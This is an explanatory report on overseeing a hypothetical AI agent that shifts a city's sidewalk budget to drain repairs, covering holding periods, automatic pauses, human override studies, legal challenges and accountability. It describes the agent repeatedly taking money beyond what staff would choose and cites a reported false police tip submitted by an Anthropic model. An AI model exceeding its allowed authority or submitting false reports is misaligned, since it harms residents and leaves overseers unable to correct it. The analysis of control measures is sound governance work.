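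Unless the city can cancel the purchase order, restoring the sidewalk budget requires a new decision to take the money from another part of the budget, such as the contingency. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists purchases among the irreversible actions that should always require approval.

A reversal may also come too late for the sidewalks, even if the money hasn't been spent. If the sidewalks manager has already cancelled a paving crew, the crew may have taken another job, and concrete work may have to wait until spring.

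All of this depends on someone noticing the bad transfer promptly, but detection can take months. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Philadelphia police learned only in October of a false tip that an Anthropic model had submitted in July.

### Holding periods and automatic pauses

A city can gain time by delaying the purchase order. During a holding period, the drains department can see the transferred money in its budget item, but the finance system rejects any purchase order that relies on it. An automatic pause instead stops the agent from making new transfers when some condition is met. The table shows where the money would be when the council met on 2 November, assuming the drains manager issued each purchase order on Friday or, if the hold lasted past Friday, as soon as it ended.

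| Remedy | Setting | Committed | Still reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Purchase order on the fifth day | $180,000 | $45,000 |
| Short hold | 10 days | $135,000 | $90,000 |
| Long hold | 30 days | $0 | $225,000 |
| Automatic pause | After two transfers out of one item | $90,000 | $0 |

Only the 30-day hold protects all the money until the council meets, but it would leave drains blocked for a month in a wet autumn. The short hold causes less delay, but it protects little of the money if the council meets once a month. It would suit a finance officer who checks the log every week.

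The pause limits how much money the agent can move, although the city has spent or committed all of that money by 2 November. Combining the pause with the 10-day hold works better than it appears to in the table. The pause would alert the finance officer on 12 October, when the second transfer went through. The hold on the first transfer would last until 15 October, so the officer would have three days to reverse both. After that, the officer could still reverse the second for another week.

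If nobody reviews the transfer during the ten-day hold, the hold only delays the money. The system should therefore notify the finance officer and the sidewalks manager on the first day. The city also needs a way to release money early in an emergency, with a named official's approval and an entry in the log, but routine early releases would defeat the purpose of the hold.

The finance system could also pause the agent by cancelling its access when the vendor changes the model, when the agent repeatedly tries to exceed a limit, or when the log stops recording. The last trigger is especially useful because a full disk could otherwise leave the agent moving money with no record of why.

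Nobody appears to have tested holding periods on a budget agent. The figures in the table are based only on calendar dates, and they would change if the drains department took three weeks to choose a contractor, as many departments do.

### Whether staff overrule the software

Staff who have the power to overrule an agent may not use it. The best evidence comes from child protection, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

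After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this fault to study whether workers noticed the errors. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were quite willing to overrule the tool, even though this required a supervisor's approval, but they still followed more than half of its mistaken labels.

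The workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The researchers suggested this was probably because workers could still consult the original call and the county's records, and because they had learned the job before the software existed. A finance officer hired after a city adopts an agent would have only the first of these advantages.

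*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior workers in Allegheny County chose to investigate more often than junior workers with similar cases and scores. Whether someone overrules the software may therefore depend on who is on duty.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which the tool's decisions would have been racially biased if workers had followed them, and workers reduced the bias by overruling it. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* credits the tool with reducing bias, citing an estimate that, among children selected for investigation, it cut the gap between Black and white children's home-removal rates from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because the first compares workers' decisions with the tool's, while the second estimates what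 changed when workers had the tool.

The strongest evidence that people add something is a randomised trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection teams access to a similar score, which they could ignore, for a random selection of families, 4,681 cases in all. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The researchers also estimated that the teams did better with the software than the software would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the trial's results, because legal and practical constraints prevented the software from deciding real cases.

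*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found much weaker effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Using about 130,000 records, the study estimated that access to the score changed decisions only modestly, mainly in low-risk cases, and that the effect faded over time. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked reliable morning and afternoon labels from before the tool was introduced, so they couldn't fully check whether the two groups had been comparable. Even so, the result suggests that workers may gradually start to ignore software, as well as stop questioning it.

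Overruling a budget agent would probably be harder than overruling any of these tools. A child protection worker has to make a decision in every case, so overruling the score only means deciding differently and, in some cases, getting a supervisor's signature. When an agent has already posted a transfer, the finance officer can accept it by doing nothing. To overrule it, the officer has to notice the transfer, decide it is wrong and post a reversal before the purchase order goes out on Friday.

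## How residents and departments can challenge a reallocation

If the finance officer leaves a bad transfer in place, the sidewalks manager or residents may want to overturn it. The manager has lost 45% of a budget, and residents may have lost repairs they were waiting for. Neither normally has a legal right to a hearing, because the transfer treats everyone in the city alike. They can challenge it in other ways, but courts will usually consider only whether the transfer was lawful, and the drains department could easily spend the money before a lawsuit is decided.

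### Why nobody gets a hearing

In the leading US case on hearings, *Bi-Metallic Investment Company v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado*, a company that owned land in Denver challenged an order by the state's tax authorities to raise the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. The company sued because it had no chance to object beforehand. Holmes (1915), writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the claim. He reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice in it, and that they are protected by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), in which the city charged particular landowners for paving a street. Those owners had a right to a hearing because the charge on each depended on individual facts.

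The storm drain transfers are much closer to the valuation order than to the paving charge. They cut sidewalk funding across the whole city, and no resident is legally entitled to a repaired sidewalk. If the city billed the owners on one street for the sidewalk outside their homes, each owner would have a much better claim to a hearing.

The agent weakens Holmes's reasoning a little, because voters' power over the people who make a rule means less if nobody chose the transfer on any of the twelve Mondays. A court would probably answer that voters can still remove the council members who allowed the agent to run, and that Holmes accepted remote power as enough. *Bi-Metallic* limits only the right to a hearing, and doesn't stop anyone from suing on the ground that a transfer was illegal or discriminatory.

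### Routes for a transfer that affects everyone

The table lists the main ways to challenge a transfer like the one from sidewalks to drains. US rules vary by state and city.

| Route | Who may use it | Deadline | Ground | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the manager or council | The department that lost the money | Whatever the city's rules set, if anything | Any, including poor judgment | Reversal or replacement money |
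| Comment at a council meeting | Usually anyone | The date of the meeting | Any | None, unless the council chooses to act |
| Public records request | Usually anyone | Before the city may destroy the record | None needed | Documents |
| Taxpayer suit (US) | Usually a resident taxpayer | Varies, and delay can defeat the claim | Illegal spending or debt | A court order that stops the spending |
| Judicial review (England) | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Promptly, and within three months | Illegality, irrationality or unfair procedure | The court may cancel the decision or declare it unlawful |
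| Objection to the accounts (England) | A registered local voter | A period of 30 working days after the year ends | An unlawful item, or a matter of public interest | A public report, or a court declaration |

A department generally can't sue its own city over a transfer, because both are part of the same legal body. A sidewalks manager who wants money back therefore has to persuade the city manager or the council, and either can return it simply because sidewalks needed it more. This is usually the quickest route, but many departments have no formal right of appeal, and a department's manager may not want to bypass their boss by going to the council.

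A formal right to appeal can fail if the money is committed before the appeal period ends. If a department has five working days to appeal a transfer made on Monday, the drains manager can commit the money with a purchase order on Friday, before the deadline. A holding period prevents this only if it lasts as long as the appeal period.

Residents can complain at a council meeting, but the public hearing on the budget is usually over before staff move any money. They can also use a records request to get the agent's log and the goal that public works gave the agent. California law gives an agency ten days, with an extension in some cases, to decide whether it will release a record, and the documents may arrive after that. The documents can't reverse a transfer, but a resident may need them to find out that software made it, or to prove in court that the wrong official approved it.

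American taxpayers have been able to sue over illegal local spending since the nineteenth century. In *Crampton v. Zabriskie* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New Jersey county board that bought land for a courthouse in December 1876 and paid with bonds that relied on money for the fiscal year beginning in December 1877. The Court held that the board had no authority to do this. It also held that, unless legislation provides otherwise, a resident taxpayer may ask a court to prevent illegal spending or an illegal debt that taxpayers would have to help repay.

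States have since written their own rules on who can bring such a suit. Massachusetts requires at least ten taxable inhabitants to sue together, while California lets a single resident sue if they have paid, within the past year, a tax that funds the local agency.

A taxpayer who challenged the twelve transfers would have to show that they were illegal. That would be fairly easy in a state that followed the South Carolina Attorney General's reasoning, because staff there could not have made any of the transfers without a vote. In North Carolina, the taxpayer could argue that public works staff had used a power that belongs only to the budget officer. But courts hearing these cases don't usually decide whether a city needs sidewalks more than drains, so if the council had validly authorised the transfers, the taxpayer would probably lose even if the agent had counted every blocked drain twice.

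### Judicial review and the audit in England

In judicial review, an English court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In Hartlepool, the fifth transfer, on 2 November, would break the council's annual limit. A resident would have until early February at the latest to bring a claim on that ground. Tower Hamlets' limits would allow all twelve transfers, so a resident there would need another ground.

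One possible ground for a challenge is that the council should have consulted the public. English law has no general duty to consult, but a duty can come from legislation, a promise or an established practice. Where one exists, the consultation has to be fair. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found that a London council had consulted unlawfully on cutting help with council tax, because it had not told residents about other ways to cover the shortfall. A council that had promised to consult before cutting pavement repairs would also have to tell residents about the alternatives. Without such a promise, twelve routine ledger entries probably wouldn't require any consultation.

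The equality duty is more promising. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to matters such as the needs of disabled people when they use their powers. Broken pavements are worse for someone in a wheelchair, and an agent whose only goal is clear drains would not have taken that into account. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty doesn't dictate a result, though, so a council could properly consider wheelchair users and still make the same cut.

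A legal challenge can also succeed too late to restore funding. North Somerset Council's 2012 budget cut funding for youth services, and Aaron Hunt, a young man who used them, challenged the decision in court. In 2013 the Court of Appeal agreed that the council had breached its equality duty and a duty to consult young people. The court gave him no remedy, because the financial year had ended and it was too late to reverse the cut.

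Under the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, local voters can question the auditor about the accounts and object to them, but this comes later still. English councils' financial year ends on 31 March, so a voter who disliked an October transfer would have to wait until at least the following spring. The voter might also have to object to the drainage spending instead of the transfer, because a council's accounts mainly record spending rather than transfers between budgets. If the auditor agrees with the objection, they can publish a report that the council must consider, or ask the court to declare the spending unlawful, but neither step returns the money to pavements.

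### When a cut reaches a particular person

A resident has stronger rights once a budget decision cuts their own benefits. In the earlier home-care example, a client could not demand a hearing on the transfer of $540,000 out of home care, but she would have a much stronger claim if a program then cut her weekly hours. US courts treat a benefit that someone already receives by law as a kind of property. The government can't take it away without due process, which normally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to contest them. In Europe, the client might also have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

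*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, shows what a resident can win. Idaho sets a yearly care budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor records each person's needs, and software uses them to calculate the budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making other adjustments.

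The plaintiffs alleged that the state had kept the formula "secret" and cut individual benefits by as much as 42%, according to Courthouse News. The court blocked the cuts because the state's notices didn't explain them. It later extended the order to everyone in the programme, which restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the extension.

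In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill examined the formula itself. The state had started with 3,512 people's records, but so many had errors or gaps that its software could use only 733, about 21%. One record listed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the resulting tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money, but they had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished manual reviews, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong.

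The remaining appeals were little help. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but no rule defined the phrase, and the manager didn't have to explain a refusal. A hearing officer could send the case back but couldn't change the budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. It also refused to let them use a key assessment booklet at the hearing, citing the publisher's copyright, so they couldn't prove that an assessor had added the scores incorrectly.

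Winmill held that the unreliable tool violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans: to improve the tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to find each participant a suitable representative, and to let participants use the booklet. He did not ban the software or require a person to set every budget. He also refused to rule that any cut made for budgetary reasons was unlawful. By the same reasoning, the home-care client might win a more accurate share of the remaining money, but not the return of the $540,000.

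Progress since then has been slow. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the parties settled in 2016 but that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system. The ACLU represents the plaintiffs, so it is not a neutral judge of what is fair. But in 2024 the court itself appointed a special master, an outside official who supervises compliance, to speed things up.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

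The Idaho case was about a bad formula. In a more recent case, people used a chatbot to choose cuts, and a senior official disagreed with the result. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million in total. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon found that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, had made the decisions.

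The endowment's staff had rated grants by how closely they related to topics that the president opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants they had rated "not applicable". For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and allowed fewer than 120 characters for the answer. He did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

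The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. He still noticed that some of them made no sense, and emailed DOGE asking it to spare grants where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI. In the same email he conceded, "It's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices and typed his name at the bottom.

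McDonald found mistakes and objected to them, but he had no real power to stop the cancellations. Most research on automation bias describes different failures of human review. A finance officer could be in McDonald's position if public works controlled the agent and the officer's login merely appeared on its transfers.

The plaintiffs also had difficulty finding out what had happened. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. These included the spreadsheets and led to sworn testimony about how Fox had used them.

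On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. ChatGPT's answers helped to show that nobody had considered the grants individually, but using ChatGPT was not itself the violation. The government had to withdraw the cancellations and could not use them as a reason to give the money to anyone else, but McMahon did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

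The May ruling could still change. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the appeal as still before the court. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, told grant recipients that the government must comply with the May ruling during the appeal. The latest ruling the Clearinghouse lists, from 5 August, only set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees.

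The finding about authority is the most useful part of the ruling for challenging an ordinary budget transfer. Moving money from sidewalks to drains doesn't punish anyone for their opinions, though an agent that cancelled arts grants might. But any transfer raises the question of who was legally entitled to decide it, and McMahon answered that by looking at who had actually made the decision rather than whose name was on the letter.

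The case also shows the value of freezing money early. In July 2025 the court temporarily barred the government from giving the funds to other recipients, so the money was still available when the plaintiffs won more than nine months later. In the sidewalk example, a drainage contractor would probably have finished the work by then.

### Appeal routes suited to agents

None of the works cited here proposes a full procedure for appealing an agent's transfers. The closest proposals and existing rules cover notice, public registers and council votes separately, and most were not written for budgets.

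The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated government systems should keep audit trails so people can learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it. Canada's directive on automated decision-making also requires notice in advance. Both focus on decisions about individuals, but for a budget transfer, the obvious person to notify is the manager who loses the money. The notice could state that an agent chose the transfer, how much the budget item has lost so far, and the deadline for objecting.

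Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their AI systems in 2020. Residents could learn from a similar register, and perhaps from New York City's annual reports, that a budget agent exists, but not what it did on a given day. A city could also publish a list of transfers with a running total for each budget item, so that residents could see, for example, how much money sidewalks had lost over time.

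The South Carolina Attorney General's opinion comes closest to a right to a council vote, since it would require a school board to act before every transfer. That would remove most of the speed that makes an agent useful. English councils have a lighter procedure, call-in, which lets a committee of councillors ask for a decision to be reconsidered before anyone carries it out. Call-in usually applies to cabinet decisions and major decisions by officers, so many small transfers would not be covered.

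A city could adapt call-in for its agent, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose any three council members, or the manager who lost the money, could demand a vote during the ten-day hold on purchase orders. The agent posts its first two transfers on 5 and 12 October. If the sidewalks manager objects on 14 October, both transfers stay on hold and the agent can't take any more money from sidewalks until the council meets on 2 November. The council would then vote on the transfers while the city could still return the $90,000. A vote to approve them would also settle most doubts about staff's authority to make them.

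Work on the drains would have to wait 19 days for that vote, which could be serious in a wet autumn. Letting residents demand a vote as well would make the procedure more open, but people in organised neighbourhoods would probably use it most. They may also report the most blocked drains, in which case the appeal would give more influence to residents whom the agent already favours.

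## Who answers for the decision

By the time the council meets on 2 November, the agent has already moved $225,000 out of the sidewalk budget, and somebody has to explain why. If staff say only that the software did it, council members have nobody to question. Members could hold the manager or finance officer in whose name the agent acts responsible, or the employee who approved a transfer, or the vendor. They could also accept responsibility themselves, since they let staff move the money, or divide it among everyone involved. The best choice depends on whether they want an explanation, compensation or somebody to blame.

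### Explaining, paying and taking the blame

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a council, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only volunteering information.

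By this definition, many of a city's controls on an agent aren't accountability. A spending cap directs the agent in advance, and nobody has to justify anything. A public log helps a forum ask good questions, but residents could read about all twelve transfers without anyone having to defend them.

A finance officer usually answers to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The auditor checks whether each entry followed the rules, while the council may care more about whether the sidewalks are safe. In Tower Hamlets, the limits would have allowed all twelve transfers, so the transfers could satisfy an auditor and still infuriate the councillors.

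The duty to explain a decision, the duty to pay for its consequences and the blame for it can fall to different people or organisations. A city manager may have to explain to the council a transfer that the manager knew nothing about. The city may owe a paving company money for a cancelled job even if everyone acted sensibly. A vendor's engineer who carelessly chose a default setting may deserve blame but will probably never appear before the council or a court.

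### The council and the officer in charge

The council has the strongest democratic reason to answer. It appropriated the money, let staff move it and set a limit that didn't account for the running total. Residents can also vote its members out, which they can't do to a finance officer or a vendor.

However, the council wrote its rule for staff and may not have known that the agent existed. Bovens also objects that collective accountability treats everyone in a body alike, so a member who opposed the rule would share the blame with its author. The council is normally the forum that questions staff. When the council itself has to answer, its forum is the electorate, which may not vote for years and will have many other issues to consider.

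Council members rarely have to pay personally for their official decisions. The city council of Fall River, Massachusetts, passed a law abolishing a department with one employee, who sued under federal civil rights law. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that local legislators are immune from such suits for their legislative acts. A vote to let staff move money would probably count as a legislative act. State spending laws can be stricter.

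A city could instead hold the manager or finance officer accountable for everything that happens below them, which Bovens calls hierarchical accountability. The head of the organisation answers to outsiders and then questions the people lower down. This arrangement gives the council one person to call, known in advance, who can demand records from every department.

The main objection is that the punishment may have little to do with what that person did. In the humanities grants case, the acting chairman's name was on termination notices that he had tried to change. Holding a finance officer responsible for an agent would be fair only if the officer could have refused it a login and can still revoke that login.

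### The person nearest the failure

Suppose a deputy finance officer approved an AI agent's third transfer out of the sidewalk budget. The deputy was the last person who could have stopped it, and the screen showed that the transfer would bring the budget's total loss to $135,000. Bovens considers it fairest to judge each official on what they contributed. By that standard, a deputy who approved the transfer without reading it bears some responsibility.

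The last person to handle a decision is the easiest to find and may get more than their share of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators judged it from a different tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

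Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe the workers were trying to unclog, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators. A deputy who sees only the agent's proposal is in a similar position to an operator reading the wrong tank.

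The person closest to a failure is sometimes at fault. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. She had a chance to prevent the crash, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had hired her to watch a machine for hours.

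How much blame the deputy deserves therefore depends largely on working conditions. A deputy who had one transfer to review, the ledger at hand and the authority to say no deserves far more blame than one who had to clear 40 proposals in one morning.

### What a vendor might have to pay

The vendor supplies the model, probably sets the defaults and can fix a fault for every city that uses its product. If it had to pay for failures, it would have a reason to look for them before its customers do. However, the vendor doesn't decide how much a city values its sidewalks. If public works left sidewalks out of the agent's goal, the agent did what its user asked.

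In the United States, a city's claim against the vendor would depend mainly on its contract. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at one year's fees. If a city pays $80,000 a year for an agent and proves a loss of $200,000, $120,000 of the loss would go unrecovered under such a cap.

The city could find it harder to prove a loss than to get past the cap. Because the $540,000 paid for drain repairs, the city is unlikely to recover the whole sum, though it might recover the cost of a cancelled paving job. It would also struggle to sue for negligence or a defective product instead of breach of contract, because American courts generally reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

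The EU's new product liability rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so they wouldn't help a council that spent its budget badly.

People affected by a decision can sometimes sue the vendor directly. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in the case and concerned employment law, but a vendor whose product makes the decision may find it harder to argue that it only supplied a tool.

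### Dividing responsibility into shares

All of these parties contributed to the decision, so it seems reasonable to give each a share of the responsibility. This works quite well for money. A contract could make the vendor pay 30% of the cost of any failure that follows a change to its model, and the city the rest. The parties would have to agree on the split beforehand, because afterwards each would have a reason to argue for a smaller share.

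The duty to explain a decision is hard to divide among several people. If five people each owe the council part of the explanation, each may describe only what somebody else did. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders can't work out who contributed what. He writes that an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An AI agent acts on an orphaned decision when it still follows a goal written by a director who left last year.

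A person is no less to blame for a decision because someone else is also at fault. A director who wrote a careless goal was just as careless even if a deputy then approved the result without reading it.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

Some philosophers think that sometimes there is nobody to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know and control what it would do. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so blaming them seems unfair. An agent that makes a new plan each week raises the same problem, because nobody could have listed its transfers in advance.

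Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that public bodies can avoid this problem through design. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility is lost because people treat the AI as able to bear it. They argue that it can't. Penalties influence officials, who care about their income, rank and time, but a developer can remove a program's response to penalties or delete its memory of them. In their view, deleting a faulty program stops it but doesn't hold it responsible, just as swatting a fly doesn't hold the fly responsible.

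Their framework has three requirements:

- Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people.
- Make sure that people can check whether the system's output is correct and appropriate.
- Use AI only where it doesn't weaken the organisation's ability to carry out the elected legislature's wishes or to provide long-term stability.

The people who answer for a decision must have real discretion over it as well as something to lose. An employee in a moral crumple zone lacks that discretion.

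Schmitz and Bryson don't require anyone to understand how the model works inside. If a system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can check its work by reading them. A deputy could likewise check the agent's count of blocked drains. But nobody can look up whether the sidewalk budget could spare $45,000, since that depends on how much the city values sidewalks.

Schmitz and Bryson think AI should not set an organisation's goals or choose between contested policies, which rules out much of what the agent did. An agent could count blocked drains and prepare the ledger entry, but a person would have to decide whether to fund drains or sidewalks. Their claim that responsibility can stay with people is convincing for an agent limited in this way, but less convincing for one that chooses which budget to cut.

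The long-term stability requirement raises another concern. Officials with different moral views notice different problems, and some will question an instruction or expose wrongdoing. If one agent replaces six budget analysts, none of them will be there to point out that sidewalks have lost funding every Monday.

The responsibility gap is also narrower in budgeting than Matthias's argument suggests. People can be to blame for an outcome without predicting its details. Someone who tells an agent to clear the drains and lets it draw on the sidewalk budget can foresee that sidewalks will lose money, even if they can't foresee a loss of $45,000 on 12 October. A true gap would exist only if people set a sensible goal, tested the agent thoroughly and imposed firm limits, and then something happened that no careful person would have expected. In that case, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

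The city could still have to explain what happened and pay for the damage. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline denied liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages without needing to find an employee at fault.

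### More freedom with closer checks

Most of these arguments treat an agent's freedom as a threat to accountability. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI can give staff more discretion and strengthen accountability at the same time. Normally, the more freedom staff have, the more their decisions vary, and the harder it is for an auditor to judge them by one standard. AI can ease this conflict by recording decisions consistently and flagging unusual ones. Managers could then let staff decide more, because they would notice problems sooner. Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, calls the result "accountable discretion".

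The idea is plausible, but the paper is mainly conceptual and its cases give mixed support. In Valencia, Spain, the SALER system flags possible irregularities in public purchasing, and civil servants decide how to respond. It gives senior officials a record they can audit, but inspectors had trouble interpreting its logic and were unsure who was responsible. In Brazil, data tools let commanders of an environmental police force follow patrols in real time. Officers said they then gave more weight to what the dashboard measured, such as how often they patrolled, than to their own judgement.

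A council with a live total for every budget item could perhaps raise its limit on staff transfers from $50,000 to $100,000 and still have better control than before. In the sidewalk example, the agent used staff's discretion far more often than staff would have, but the council got no extra information. Goldsmith and Yang, who want human judgment to remain the final authority, would not approve of that arrangement. They also warn that a city that treats AI as a technical purchase may let the vendor make value judgments that belong to the public.

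### North Carolina: a signature and personal liability

Public finance laws settled part of this question long before AI by naming an official who must check each commitment. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Budgetary accounting for appropriations* (G.S. 159-28), a local government may take on an obligation only if an appropriation authorises it and has enough uncommitted money left. The finance officer, or a deputy approved by the governing board, normally signs a certificate on the contract or purchase order to confirm this check, called a preaudit. An obligation that breaks these rules is invalid, and the supplier can't enforce it.

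An officer or employee who takes on an obligation in violation of the rules is personally liable for the sum. A finance officer who gives a false certificate is likewise liable for any money it illegally commits. The governing board decides whether to claim on the official's bond and whether to seek the rest from the official. Board members may sometimes approve a bill that the finance officer has refused, but if the payment breaks the law, each member who voted for it is personally liable for the full amount.

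The preaudit wouldn't have stopped the transfers, because it applies only when the drains manager orders the work. By then the ledger shows an extra $45,000 for drains, so the order passes.

However, if staff had no authority to make the transfer, the extra money isn't legally available to spend. A finance officer who certified four purchase orders for $45,000 each could face a claim for up to $180,000.

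North Carolina also lets software replace the signature. The system must confirm that an appropriation exists and has enough money left, and show in real time whether spending complies with the budget. The finance officer certifies the system to the state once a year, and the state can revoke the certification if the last annual audit found that the city had broken its budget rules. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer publishes a list of verified certifications, so residents can check whether a city has one. Coates' Canons' *When May a Local Government, Public Authority, or Local School Administrative Unit* (2026) stresses that an automated system doesn't exempt a city from the preaudit, which must happen before the city commits the money.

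An agent could therefore issue a purchase order and a certified system could pass it without anyone looking at it that day. The statute makes an "officer or employee" liable for an unlawful obligation, and an agent is neither. A court might decide that whoever gave the agent its login caused any payment that followed, but the statute doesn't address this. The finance officer would have signed nothing for that order, and the yearly certification could be accurate even if the order was unlawful. Personal liability, which is clearest when a person signs, is doubtful when software both starts and checks the purchase.

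A city could give an AI agent a fixed allowance for purchases, as is common with payment cards. Instead of checking each card purchase, a finance officer can check and set aside a month's expected spending in advance. For example, a parks department might get $5,000, and the officer must check again before it spends more. With a similar allowance for an agent, a person would be responsible for every increase.

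The quarterly budget reports that North Carolina requires for electronic payments would be less useful because the agent makes all twelve transfers in one quarter.

### England: a duty the finance officer can't hand over

In England, a council is responsible for its own finances, but section 151 of the Local Government Act 1972 requires it to put one officer in charge of them, as the Local Government Association explains. This officer, often called the section 151 officer, has a duty to warn of financial problems.

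Under the *Local Government Finance Act 1988, Section 114* (1988), the council's chief finance officer must make a report if it appears that the council or someone working for it has made, or is about to make, a decision that involves unlawful spending. The officer must also report if the council is likely to spend more in a year than it has available. The officer must do this personally, and a nominated member of staff may take over only if the officer is absent or ill, so an AI agent can't perform the duty.

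People usually call these reports section 114 notices. Turner explains in *No such thing as a s114 notice* that a report on unlawful spending suspends that spending until the council has considered the report, at a meeting within 21 days. Decisions by a council's cabinet fall under a similar section, 114A. A report on overspending has a wider effect, because the council then needs the finance officer's permission to make new agreements that involve spending.

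By November 2023, fourteen councils had issued section 114 notices, according to the Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices*. Nearly all did so because they couldn't balance their budgets. Only Northumberland's notice and Nottingham's first notice concerned unlawful spending.

The twelve transfers could never trigger an overspending report, because they leave the council's total spending unchanged. A report on unlawful spending is possible in Hartlepool, where the fifth transfer on 2 November would exceed the council's annual limit, so the drain repairs might lack authority. The council would then have to meet by 23 November. A sensible finance officer would probably reverse the transfer before a report was needed.

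The section refers to decisions by the council, its committees and people who hold office or employment under it, and an AI agent holds neither. A court would probably still treat the agent's act as the council's own, because otherwise a council could avoid the duty by automating its decisions. A more practical difficulty is that the duty depends on what "appears" to the finance officer, who may never see transfers that an agent posts overnight.

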